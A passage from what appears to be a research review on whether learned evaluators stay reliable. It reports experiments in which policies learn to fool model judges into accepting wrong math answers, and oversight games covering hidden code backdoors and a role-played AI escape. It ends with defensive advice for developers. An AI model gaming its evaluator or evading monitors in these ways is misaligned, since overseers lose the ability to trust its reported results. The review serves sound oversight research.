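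Two models can also adopt different values after identical alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they first trained the models on different documents about how they were meant to behave. This resembles Ng and Russell's finding that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. The midtraining experiments concern values and unfamiliar situations, so they are only indirect evidence about new combinations of instructions.

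### Does the evaluator stay reliable under optimization?

Direct experiments that train policies against fixed evaluators are strong evidence against this assumption as a general rule. They haven't shown whether the problem is worse on held-out combinations. A recent study examines whether the problem depends on the evaluator's quality or on how much stronger the evaluator is than the policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with a model judge's confidence in each answer as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. These are the results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

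| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% |

Better judges were harder to fool, but even the best accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. Across all 12 pairings of judge and policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when its reward was based on the correct answers instead, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the earlier pairings. The smaller policy made no clear progress with either reward.

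The 0.5B policy reached the main threshold for fooling its 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did with its 7B judge. If the gap in ability decided how quickly a policy fools its judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long, because its gap was larger. The result suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy, but Wang could not separate the two statistically with only 12 pairings. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a stronger model.

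### Does the gap persist as policies improve?

Engels and colleagues measured how an overseer's success changes with the gap in ability. They had language models compete in four games, with one side trying to defeat oversight and the other trying to maintain it. Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance that one player beats another:

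p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating in the game, and E_H is the rating of the system it oversees. If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. They expected a model to gain nothing in a game until it had the minimum ability to play, then improve steadily, and finally stop improving once it played perfectly. They also estimated the success of nested oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The last column gives the estimate when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

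| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a player with a secret role | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | Helps overseers, with little effect on debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect deliberately hidden faults in programs | Helps the writers of faults more | 10.0% |
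| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | Helps overseers, with little effect on the AI | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. In another debate test, which used yes-or-no questions, more capable models were only slightly better as judges or debaters. The figure for Backdoor Code may be too discouraging, because although stronger models wrote more hidden faults that worked, these were no harder to detect. The wargames relied on role play and another model's account of what happened, so they are weak evidence about real escapes.

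Nested oversight succeeds only if every stage does, so adding stages doesn't always help. In a game where an overseer and a system of equal general ability each have a 50% chance of winning, and each point of general ability adds one Elo point to either side's rating, direct oversight of a system 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. Adding one intermediate model halves the gap at each stage, but the chance that both stages succeed is only about 6%. If judging is easier than doing, so that the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-stage version about 58%. In this example, the extra stage helps only if the overseer has some advantage of this kind.

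These games pit overseers against deliberate opponents and don't withhold combinations of instructions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes similar findings from earlier research, in which weak language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

*FormalJudge* (2026) found a similar decline in detecting deception. It paired judges and agents from the Qwen-2.5 family, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and letting the judges reason in writing did not consistently help. In the paper's own method, a language model extracted simple facts from the agent's behaviour and a logic program combined them. This method stayed above 90% accuracy with agents of every size, even when the language model had only 7 billion parameters. Because a program combined the facts, the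 result is evidence for splitting up judgments, not for a learned evaluator's ability to combine requirements.

Good oversight also depends on more than general ability. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models watched AI agents at work and could intervene before the agents failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with a net gain of 29.1 points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically tied with it at 27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol trailed both by at least 6 points. It wrote about 1,000 tokens at each check, versus about 5,900 for Gemini and 8,700 for DeepSeek, so some of the difference may come from how much each model reasoned. The test did not balance successes and failures for each agent, which makes it harder to separate the supervisors' skill from the effects of the agents they supervised.

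For factual knowledge, the gap between judging and producing answers seems to be temporary. Davidson and colleagues found, in both their training experiments and large commercial models, that verification came first and recall caught up once a model had enough information about a subject. Models mastered both sooner for share prices, which many sources report, than for basketball scores, and never fully mastered both for winning lottery numbers. A policy that learns more facts may therefore catch up with its evaluator, but these results don't establish whether the same happens with new combinations of instructions.

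### Using learned evaluators more safely

Developers can test an evaluator on held-out combinations before they use it to train a policy or select its outputs. They would withhold some pairs of requirements from the evaluator's training and include near misses in the test. If the evaluator is a pretrained model whose training data they can't inspect, the closest substitute is to test it on pairs of requirements that rarely occur together.

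They can also split a judgment into parts and leave exact checks to a program. In one of Wang's examples, the 7B judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, an error that a program checking the arithmetic would have caught. For the remaining judgments, Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up an evaluation and another look for anything the first has left out. When requirements depend on one another, someone still has to check the result as a whole.

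Finally, developers can compare the evaluator's acceptance rate with the policy's true success rate on a sample of outcomes throughout training. When Wang trained the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge, the judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would have thought the policy was improving. Developers need separate figures for trained and held-out combinations, since an average dominated by familiar instructions could hide a failure on new ones. They also need to repeat the test whenever they replace the policy, because a new policy may make mistakes that the old one never did.
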